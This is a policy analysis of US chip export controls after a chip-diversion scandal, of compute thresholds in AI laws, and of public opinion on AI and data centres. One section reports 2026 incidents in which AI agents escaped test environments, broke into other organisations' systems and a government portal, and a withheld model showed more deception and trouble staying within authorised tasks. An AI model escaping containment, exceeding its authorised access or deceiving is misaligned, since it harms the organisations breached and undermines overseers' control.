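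Trump met Xi in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, so each of the three reported approvals fell close to a summit. That gave anyone who feared a quarrel with China a reason to wait. Yet Bessent, who pressed hardest for action, had been defending the trade truce in public and had called the H20 restriction a negotiating chip the year before. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, sided with him against Lutnick, so the dispute was not simply between trade officials and security officials.

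### The remote-access rule

The government released the remote-access rule on 16 November, eleven days after the Oval Office meeting, and it took effect on 19 November. The rule requires a licence for the chips rather than for their rental, and whether a seller needs one depends on what it knows about the data centre's customers.

A distributor selling servers to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, needs a licence if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP in total to customers with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China. This applies even though the chips will never enter China. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts linked data centres together if they share resources and balance work as one system. The licence requirement also applies if a centre starts serving such customers later, even if the centre's owner took no part in the original sale. The rule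 has no exemption for foreign-made goods with only a little American content, though US controls often include one.

Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS is taking public comments until 19 January, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. The firm also thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals are open to challenge.

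A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whether or not the buyer serves Chinese customers. Companies with American headquarters are exempt, although their suppliers must report the transactions. BIS cited the risk of diversion. None of the five countries had been among the eighteen close partners in the AI Diffusion Rule, so BIS restored licensing for a few of the countries that rule had covered in the same document that removed most of it.

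Megaspeed is based in Singapore and has some of its data centres in Malaysia, so the case may have influenced the choice of countries. Other parts of the rule have no visible connection to the case. For example, BIS made it harder for chip factories and packaging companies to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted data-centre chip. BIS would have had no reason to add that provision if it were responding only to Megaspeed.

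The range of subjects also suggests that much of the drafting came before November. BIS needed about half a year for the October 2022 rule, so eleven days would be very little time to write a control on data centres, revise the rules for chip factories, choose five countries and repeal a worldwide licensing scheme. No official has said when the drafting began, but officials could already build on the House bill and the January reporting requirement.

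The dispute with Commerce may explain why BIS credited its own regulation to the Treasury, which Bessent runs, and the National Security Council, whose staff Rubio oversees as national security adviser. Both men had argued against Lutnick on 5 November. If the Axios account is right, the officials who had lost patience with Commerce wrote the rule themselves and BIS issued it. BIS announced the rule without mentioning Megaspeed. It said that growth in cloud computing had made it easier to use American chips remotely, which had been true for years.

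The scandal helps explain the release date. The rule came out the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to see Xi. Officials worried about Chinese retaliation would normally have waited until he was home. By then, however, waiting had become politically risky. Huang had resigned as chief executive, reporters were asking why Commerce had done nothing, and Morrison Foerster noted predictions of intense oversight from Congress. Lutnick's warning proved too pessimistic, at least for this rule, since the Shenzhen meeting took place and the truce survived.

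The administration left at least one gap in the controls open during the scandal. On 9 November, BIS extended its suspension of the affiliates rule, which is also aimed at circumvention but had become part of the trade truce. The scandal seems to have overcome the administration's caution about restricting rented chips without ending its willingness to trade controls for concessions.

### Three bills in the defence bill

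BIS can withdraw a rule as quickly as it issued it, as happened with the Diffusion Rule, so the bills matter even where they overlap with what BIS has already done. The House released its final text on 8 December. Chris McGuire, who served on President Biden's National Security Council, said the text would make Commerce require licences for remote access (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). That would make the aim of the November rule a legal duty, which a later president could not drop through a press release.

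The AI OVERWATCH Act, led by Senator Jim Banks, would give Congress power over exports of advanced AI chips. It would also block sales of Nvidia Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The administration already bars the most advanced chips from China, so the immediate effect on sales may be small. The larger change would be to the president's authority. He approved sales of the H200 in December 2025, but he could not approve sales of Blackwell-class chips to these countries while the block was in force.

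The Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips so that officials can detect diversion. It is the bill most closely related to the allegations against Megaspeed.

McGuire said negotiators had softened the MATCH Act, the bill on chipmaking equipment, but that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today. Negotiators evidently still had to compromise on equipment despite the scandal.

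As of 9 December 2026, none of the three was law. The House could vote on the defence bill that week, and The Business Times reported that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days. The Senate and the president would still have to approve the bill. The US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) runs to more than 4,000 pages and also covers water projects, forests and the State Department. A member who opposes the chip measures would have to vote against the whole bill or persuade the negotiators to reopen the text.

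### What the scandal caused

The scandal probably determined when the remote-access rule came out, and it improved the bills' chances of surviving the final negotiations, but it did not create any of these measures. The evidence for its effect on the rule is stronger than the evidence for its effect on the bills.

The Megaspeed case shows how the government responded to the same allegation before and after it became public, a comparison rarely possible in this subject. In May 2026, President Trump, Lutnick and other senior officials already had the memo with the espionage allegation. Several of them wanted action, and Trump reportedly agreed, but nothing followed for six months. After the allegation became a public scandal, the government issued a broad rule within two weeks. Officials had learned little new about the threat, but members of Congress, reporters and Nvidia's investors now knew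 about it too and could ask who had delayed action.

The comparison is imperfect, partly because the midterm elections had just passed, which may have freed the administration to make a decision it had put off. The Axios sources also spoke mainly of action against companies suspected of diversion, whereas the rule covers every large data centre with Chinese customers, so Trump's reported approvals in May and August may have been for something narrower. Even so, the elections alone would not explain why the rule came out on the eve of a summit.

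The defence bill's ordinary schedule better explains the timing of the bills. Negotiators settle the text in December, as they did in 2025, when they dropped the GAIN AI Act. The scandal broke about a month before that deadline. If it had broken in January, the anger would have had to last most of a year to influence the text.

News coverage tends to give the scandal more credit than the dates support. Shepardson and Freifeld write that the bills gained momentum from it, and The Business Times reported that criticism of Huang "propelled lawmakers to back the package". Both claims are plausible, but Senator Tim Scott approved the bills before he opened the hearing with Huang, so nothing Huang said there can explain that decision. The White House had also been less hostile than in 2025 since at least the summer. The same defence text would ban Chinese vehicles until at least 2042, which carmakers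 lobbied for and which is unrelated to Megaspeed. Congress was evidently ready to restrict trade with China in several areas.

Only the chip-tracking bill responds directly to diversion. A ban on licensed Blackwell sales does not stop anyone from moving chips without a licence, and limits on Dutch and Japanese equipment do not affect a Singaporean data-centre company. If members had only wanted to stop smuggling, tracking and more money for enforcement would have been enough. This suggests that the scandal helped the other two bills by weakening their opponents. It made it harder for Nvidia to argue that Congress should trust the company, and for Commerce to argue that Congress should leave licensing to the department.

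People who wanted stricter controls quickly saw the scandal as an opportunity. On 23 November, two weeks after it broke, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, published *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, in which Scissors and Wong (2026) accused Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" that China could exploit. By then, bills that could benefit from the scandal had been in Congress for months. Birkland's work on focusing events would lead one to expect this response, although the Megaspeed affair fits his definition imperfectly because officials knew of the allegations long before the public did.

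The affair is also weak evidence of how governments respond to dangerous AI. The alleged wrongdoing was espionage and the diversion of goods, and a similar scandal over jet engines might have led to similar demands. No AI system had caused harm or shown an alarming new ability. The resulting measures therefore restrict who may buy, rent or make chips, and put no limit on what an American company may train. BIS even removed a control on the models themselves when it repealed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November, deleting the export category for the weights of advanced AI models.

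## Do alarming AI capabilities lead to binding rules on compute?

The Megaspeed affair led to a binding chip rule within two weeks, although no AI system had done anything alarming. When AI systems themselves have caused alarm, governments have mostly asked developers for reports, tests and promises. A few laws use compute to determine which developers they cover, but none of them limits how much compute anyone may use.

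### ChatGPT and the American threshold

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 only partly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. Its success was sudden, and officials and the public learned of it at the same time, but it was not a disaster. Even so, Leicht (2024) recalls in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that groups worried about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) saw a policy window opening and worked hard to use it.

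The White House first sought voluntary promises from AI companies. In May 2023 it called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and in July leading developers accepted the pledges in its *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. President Biden then imposed binding duties through Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October, eleven months after ChatGPT's release.

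The order set two compute thresholds (Nicholas Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). One applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the other to data centres capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A data centre exactly at the second threshold, running at full speed, would take just under twelve days to reach the first. Developers of models above the first threshold had to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests, but the order did not require anyone to get permission to train a model.

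The White House meant both numbers to last only until the commerce secretary set better ones. The idea of tracking AI through compute predated ChatGPT, and Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, was a CSET alumnus. The model threshold was about five times Belfield's estimate for GPT-4, so it probably covered no model then on the market. Officials wanted notice of the next generation of models and were not responding to harm from an existing one.

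They may also have settled for reporting because a president could require it without Congress. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Requiring a licence to train large models would probably have taken legislation.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) complained that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The administration evidently objected less to the reports than to what might follow them. The election explains when he revoked the order, and nothing suggests that officials had come to think AI was less capable.

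### How Europe arrived at a lower number

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT, with no compute threshold. The draft regulated AI by use, such as hiring or policing, which worked poorly for models that people could use for almost anything. Leicht writes that safety advocates pushed mainly to bring such general-purpose models into the act. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding duties on them in November 2023. The following month, negotiators agreed on a compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties on general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

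If Belfield's estimate is right, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, twice the European threshold. The EU law therefore covered models already in use, unlike the American order. The law presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model as posing such risk based on its capabilities. But Caputo expects the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives a regulator with few staff a clear cutoff.

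The AI Act's coverage of general-purpose models is the best case for the claim that striking AI progress leads to binding rules, but it depended on a bill that was already well advanced. Negotiators could add these models to the bill much as American senators attach chip measures to the defence bill. A separate law proposed after ChatGPT would almost certainly have taken longer.

### California's veto and the two state laws

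In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough compute to train such a model. That provision would have regulated the supply of compute directly, which few domestic proposals have tried to do.

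Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected in part to its threshold, arguing that a rule aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. Leicht adds that most vocal critics kept opposing the bill even after substantial concessions, and he expected them to be better organised next time.

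Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report emphasised transparency. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report "perhaps gave the green light" to Wiener, who rewrote another bill, SB 53, the month after the report's final version appeared. The California Legislature (2025) lists three advocacy groups as sponsors of SB 53: Economic Security California Action and Encode, which had also sponsored SB 1047, and the Secure AI Project. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), calls the vetoed bill a stricter version of the new law.

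SB 53 requires AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law drops the duty on cluster operators. Its provision on the supply of compute calls for California to plan a public cloud, CalCompute, which would make more compute available to researchers.

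New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December and signed negotiated amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought the act close to California's law and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

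Both states still use compute to decide who is covered. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that a model counts as "frontier" if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer's duties then depend on its revenue, and the heaviest apply to companies that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trains a model above the compute threshold has only the lighter duties, while a company with $600 million in revenue whose models all stay below it has none.

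It is hard to connect either law to a particular event. Lawmakers acted long after ChatGPT's release, and no AI accident in 2025 explains their timing. The compute threshold came from the order Trump had revoked that January, so a threshold that no longer applied federally became state law twice within the year. Kingdon's theory accounts for this better than Birkland's, because advocates had a definition ready and kept proposing it until a governor would sign it into law.

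On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that went beyond a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It is unclear whether this threat helped weaken the final version of the act, because New York had good reason to match California anyway.

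### Claude Mythos and the order of June 2026

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could already find thousands of security flaws in software the internet depends on, which worried officials. Bracy (2026), in *AI risks are here*, partly credits the model with turning a "regulatory winter" into a "regulatory spring". Trump administration officials had reportedly debated for months how to balance competing aims against the danger that advanced models would speed up cyberattacks, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026).

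Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". According to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026), the delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks and technology executives. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) mentions concerns that the order could hurt American competitiveness. Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June. The final text gave the government 30 days of access to new models before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

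The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* makes early government access to AI models voluntary. A developer may ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model" and, if it is, may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The definition does not depend on compute, and this section of the order cannot be used to create a compulsory licence. The order's binding instructions are for the government. For instance, officials had to tighten the cyber defences of federal agencies and set up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws.

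The evidence linking the order to Mythos is good but circumstantial. The subject and timing fit, but the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), doesn't name a model. It says that new security considerations emerge "as AI capabilities increase". The order is probably the clearest federal response to a new AI ability, as opposed to an accident or a scandal, but it became weaker in the two weeks before Trump signed it.

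The administration had finished the voluntary testing framework by 3 August, around the order's 60-day deadline. An official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details of the framework's contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026).

### The summer's incidents and the White House Accord

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July (Revell 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*).

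Other companies then reported their own incidents, listed in ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Anthropic's models had hacked into three organisations during testing, a Meta model had hacked another company, and Google's Gemini had hacked three companies in May. Australia's prime minister said an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics portal on 18 June, and complained that the company took too long to reveal it. OpenAI also found that its agents had used several American government websites in unexpected ways.

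On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the company had "an extremely high bar" for safety. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that the model had shown more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI made the decision itself. It had also paused training of its most advanced models, in September or earlier. That pause was the only response described here to the year's incidents that stopped anyone from using compute, and OpenAI could end it at any time.

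The day after the Astra announcement, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred name for AI). The companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to review the results, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and none of its steps concerns compute. Microsoft and Amazon, which rent out large amounts of computing power, did not sign.

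Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. NPR reports that the White House meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about the technology, and that Trump also used it to discuss local opposition to data centres, so the incidents were probably one cause among several. The Astra decision was probably not a cause, because it came only a day earlier and the White House is unlikely to have arranged the meeting overnight.

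The accord may not have changed the companies' behaviour much, because some were already taking similar measures. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler of Brookings objects that the companies can still decide the scope of their own oversight.

Its terms have since become more specific. In early December the six companies agreed to form safety teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board review by then. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the pledges are still voluntary.

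### Attacks by people using AI

People using AI caused much of the trouble in the autumn of 2026. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

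These warnings are not binding, and a compute threshold would not have been an obvious remedy. The British agency said attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access. Neither involves a new training run, so a training threshold would not apply. The agency also thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The June order had already instructed the US attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which is a more direct way to deal with attackers.

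The table compares the cases and gives the delay from each event to the response. Including a case does not imply that the event caused the response.

| Event | Response | Delay | Legal force | Role of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 11 months | Binding until January 2025 | Reporting above 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | EU agreement on general-purpose models, December 2023 | About 12 months | Binding | Presumption of risk above 10<sup>25</sup> |
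| ChatGPT, November 2022 | California's SB 1047, September 2024 | 22 months | None, after the veto | Safety duties above 10<sup>26</sup>, checks on cluster customers |
| No single event | California's SB 53, September 2025 | None to measure | Binding | Defines frontier models at 10<sup>26</sup> |
| No single event | New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | None to measure | Binding from January 2027 | Defines frontier models at 10<sup>26</sup> |
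| Concern over Claude Mythos, by May 2026 | US executive order, June 2026 | Weeks | Voluntary for developers | None |
| Hugging Face and later incidents, from July 2026 | White House Accord, September 2026 | About 10 weeks | Voluntary | None |
| Tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI holds back the model, September 2026 | Unclear | Company decision | None |
| AI-assisted attacks, from September 2026 | British and American warnings, November and December 2026 | 2 to 3 months | None | None |

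Governments adopted or drafted all the rules that mention compute before the incidents of 2026. When AI systems began breaking into other organisations, the American response came faster but was voluntary and did not cover compute.

### Why alarm rarely leads to limits on compute

This is partly because few incidents have an obvious connection to the amount of compute behind a model. Industry critics quoted by ABC News blame many of the hacks on poor security at the companies. The security firm Irregular ran the tests in both the Google and Meta cases, and Meta blamed its incident on a "misconfiguration" that let the model reach the internet. If a poorly isolated test environment was at fault, an official would sensibly ask for better isolation and an outside audit. A limit on training compute would have prevented the incident only if it had stopped the model from being trained.

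Slower harms are even harder to attribute. At a conference Bracy covered, Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute said of children and chatbots that "causal relationships are hard to prove". He recalled that gathering enough evidence to act on social media had taken whistleblowers and internal studies. Companies also hold most of the information about their own models. Google disclosed the Gemini hacks only after a newspaper asked about them. A government that learns of incidents this way has good reason to start with reporting duties, so the popularity of these duties does not necessarily mean that officials are avoiding stronger measures.

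Fear of falling behind China better explains the weak federal response. On the day he signed the accord, Trump described AI as a race with no "second place". The United States and China had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but he played down further cooperation, saying "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." A domestic limit on compute would slow American developers immediately, while an export control slows Chinese ones. The same rivalry can therefore produce strict rules on chips going abroad and almost none on training at home, which is roughly what the United States has. The rivalry explains less about California, which passed a binding law even though many of the leading developers are based there.

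Changes in how developers build models have also made compute a less convincing basis for regulatory thresholds. Caputo explains that thresholds made sense while most progress came from pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Researchers had found "scaling laws" that relate a model's performance to its data and compute, so a regulator who knew those inputs could roughly predict the result. Reasoning models weaken that relationship because they rely on the later training that Ball pointed to and also use extra computation while working on an answer. The EU counts the "cumulative compute" used in training, which can be read to include the later stages but hardly covers the computation used to produce each answer.

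Caputo wrote in early 2025, when some researchers thought pretraining was reaching its limits. Others disagreed, and AI has advanced very quickly since. Either way, his point about thresholds holds if a growing share of a model's ability comes from sources other than pretraining. The June 2026 order deals with the problem by testing what models can do. But a model can only be tested once it exists, and compute thresholds were attractive because they avoid that delay. Because the test is classified, outsiders also cannot tell whether officials chose a sensible cutoff.

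Leicht gives a political explanation. Rules against future dangers attract more opponents than supporters because they impose paperwork now and bring benefits later, if at all. Advocates of such rules have to describe the dangers vividly, and they lose credibility when the dangers are slow to arrive. He thinks this happened with warnings about AI-designed pathogens, which left some officials expecting the threat sooner than the evidence justified. In 2024, he suggested that advocates might have done better to wait until the risks were more tangible.

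So far, the events of 2026 do not support that suggestion, though they are only a partial test of it. The risks had become tangible, yet the federal government adopted no binding rule for developers in response. Leicht could reply that the opposition he had warned about was already organised by then, and the reported calls to Trump in May fit that account. But the presidency had also changed hands, and Trump had promised not to "stifle" AI, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier campaigns mattered.

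It may also be too early to judge. Biden's order came eleven months after ChatGPT's release, and eleven months after the Hugging Face disclosure would be June 2027. The accord states that it may make sense "over time" to turn its steps into law. But those steps are controls, audits and board reviews, so even a law that adopted all of them would not limit compute.

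## Does public concern decide when governments act?

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast and that the government has done too little to regulate it, but this has had little visible effect on when Washington acts. This is partly because polls mix three kinds of concern: agreeing with a rule when a pollster describes it, naming AI as one of the country's main problems, and choosing a candidate because of it. Politicians have most to fear from the third. In the November 2026 midterm elections, data centre construction was the AI issue that came closest to deciding people's votes.

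### Agreement when asked

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's (2026) survey of 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026, 65 per cent thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans. In late February, Pew asked adults whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. 63 per cent chose "too quickly" and 2 per cent "too slowly", according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). But 67 per cent of the 5,119 people in that survey distrusted the government to regulate AI, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Officials could read these answers as a demand for strict rules or as a sign that voters would not believe in them.

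Few pollsters have asked about chip exports. The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,023 likely voters on 18 June 2026. Support was 66 per cent for the AI OVERWATCH Act, 63 per cent for the MATCH Act and 60 per cent for the Chip Security Act, with no more than 15 per cent opposed to any of them. The institute is a policy group whose director praised "smart export controls" when he released the results, and the questions were easy to agree with. According to the institute's published wording, respondents were told that the Chip Security Act would make exporters add checks and report signs of chips reaching banned countries or users, but not what this might cost anyone. Even so, 23 per cent of respondents, and 30 per cent of independents, were unsure about the MATCH Act.

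Support looks much weaker when people can easily decline to take a side. The polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 adults whether they approved of policies that restrict China's access to "critical technologies, such as AI". Its *China tech-access restrictions leave many Americans undecided* reports that 44 per cent were neutral, 40 per cent approved and 17 per cent disapproved. The two surveys differ in date, sample and subject, so the gap between them is only suggestive. But Verasight conducted its interviews from 9 to 15 April 2025, the week in which the Trump administration restricted Nvidia's H20, and the largest group of respondents was neutral on that kind of policy.

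The public also wants things that conflict. Before Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026, the think tank American Compass found that younger Americans overwhelmingly rejected selling China the most advanced chips. Yet 66 per cent of all respondents wanted Trump to seek a deal that would increase economic cooperation with China, and only 12 per cent wanted a hard line that would separate the two economies. Trump could therefore have claimed public support either for tightening the chip controls or for trading some away.

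### Few people name AI as the main problem

Every month Gallup asks an open question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" From April to September 2026, no more than 1 per cent of respondents in any month named computers or technology, and no more than 1 per cent named China (Gallup, *Most Important Problem*, 2026). These figures probably understate concern about AI, since someone who fears losing a job to it may answer "unemployment". Still, a senator who read these results would not expect chip exports to decide many votes.

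Election surveys produced a similar ranking. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy.

When pollsters asked about data centres directly, they were a major factor for more than half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), which drew on the network's exit polls. That is compatible with Gallup's 1 per cent, because a voter can have many major factors but only one most important problem. Most opponents of data centres voted Democratic. Most Republicans also opposed having one built nearby, but they still voted mainly for Republicans, which suggests a limit to how far the issue could change votes.

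### Why data centres drew a crowd

Export controls do ordinary voters no harm that they would notice. A data centre, by contrast, may be noisy, use a lot of water and electricity, and take up a large piece of land. Its neighbours are the kind of small, concentrated group that Olson would expect to organise. They can also object when the data centre seeks local permits, whereas BIS can write a chip rule without holding a hearing.

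Voters turned against building data centres in just over a year. In March 2025, 65 per cent supported building them across the country and 14 per cent opposed it, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026). By April 2026, about 36 per cent supported it and 53 per cent opposed it.

Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) suggests that much of this is worry about AI. People cannot easily stop a technology company from releasing a model, so they fight the data centre instead. Change Research's April survey gives this idea only weak support. Opposition was 55 per cent in the half of the test that mentioned that data centres power technologies such as AI, and 51 per cent in the half that described them only as places that store and process data. Many respondents may have known about the link to AI anyway, so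 the test cannot rule the idea out. Polling described in the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) points to a more local motive, since people's views depended most on whether they expected a data centre to make their community a better or worse place to live.

### What the moratoria regulate

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium on new data centres. Its bill, LD 307, would have barred those of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The sponsor wanted to give the state time to write rules before the industry arrived. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on 24 April 2026. The Rockefeller Institute (2026) notes that she also supported a pause and would have signed the bill if it had exempted one project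 at a former paper mill.

On 14 July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul issued Executive Order 62, which paused state environmental permits for data centres that use, or could use, 50 megawatts or more, according to Linklaters (2026). Her office said the pause would last up to a year, but the order itself sets no such limit, according to Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The legislature had already passed a stricter bill, and Hochul's office said she issued the order to move quickly while she reviewed the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *New York Becomes First State to Impose Data Center Moratorium*.

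These measures regulate buildings and electricity. The stated aims of New York's order are to protect the environment and the power grid (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*). The order sets its threshold in megawatts, so it treats a data centre that trains a frontier model like one that stores company records. It puts no duty on AI developers, who can train the same model in another state. Most other restrictions are municipal (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*), so developers can build in many other places.

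If enough states copied New York, however, the moratoria would slow the growth of American computing capacity, which no federal AI rule was designed to do. Hochul has acted more firmly on data centres than on AI safety. In March 2026 she signed the amendments that weakened the RAISE Act, and less than four months later she imposed a moratorium on the largest data centres, although New York had hardly any.

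### What happened in the midterms

Voters chose to restrict data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five towns there, including Granville and Urbana, approved outright bans, and four others banned sites using more than 25 megawatts. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so the results exaggerate how one-sided national opinion is. CBS's exit polls, which found large majorities nationwide against local data centre construction, are better evidence of national opinion.

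Candidates campaigned on the issue too. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and won. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause in construction, as has Gina Hinojosa, who won in Texas. Some officials acted before the vote. According to Brookings, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, imposed new rules on data centres after his Republican opponent attacked him as too friendly to technology companies.

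Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot coordinate with candidates, concentrated on AI regulation more broadly. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that those focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The main rivals were Leading the Future and the pro-safeguard Public First. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) cites federal records showing that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on one New York candidate, Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act. Bores, whom Leading the Future opposed, lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

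By late October only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest such expenditure was $4.8 million from Leading the Future in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

The 2026 midterm results are weak evidence of what voters think about AI. Democrats won control of Congress in an election where most voters seemed exhausted and exasperated by Trump, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those whom the pro-safeguard side supported. A swing against the president's party explains those losses better than any view of AI does. Ohio is also a poor test of AI money, because White (2026) shows in *How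 crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the $64 million spent to stop Brown came from the cryptocurrency industry. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped shape key races, but only the ballot measures isolate opinion about data centres, and none of them concerned AI models or chip exports.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most restrictive AI bill of the year, which has not become law. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

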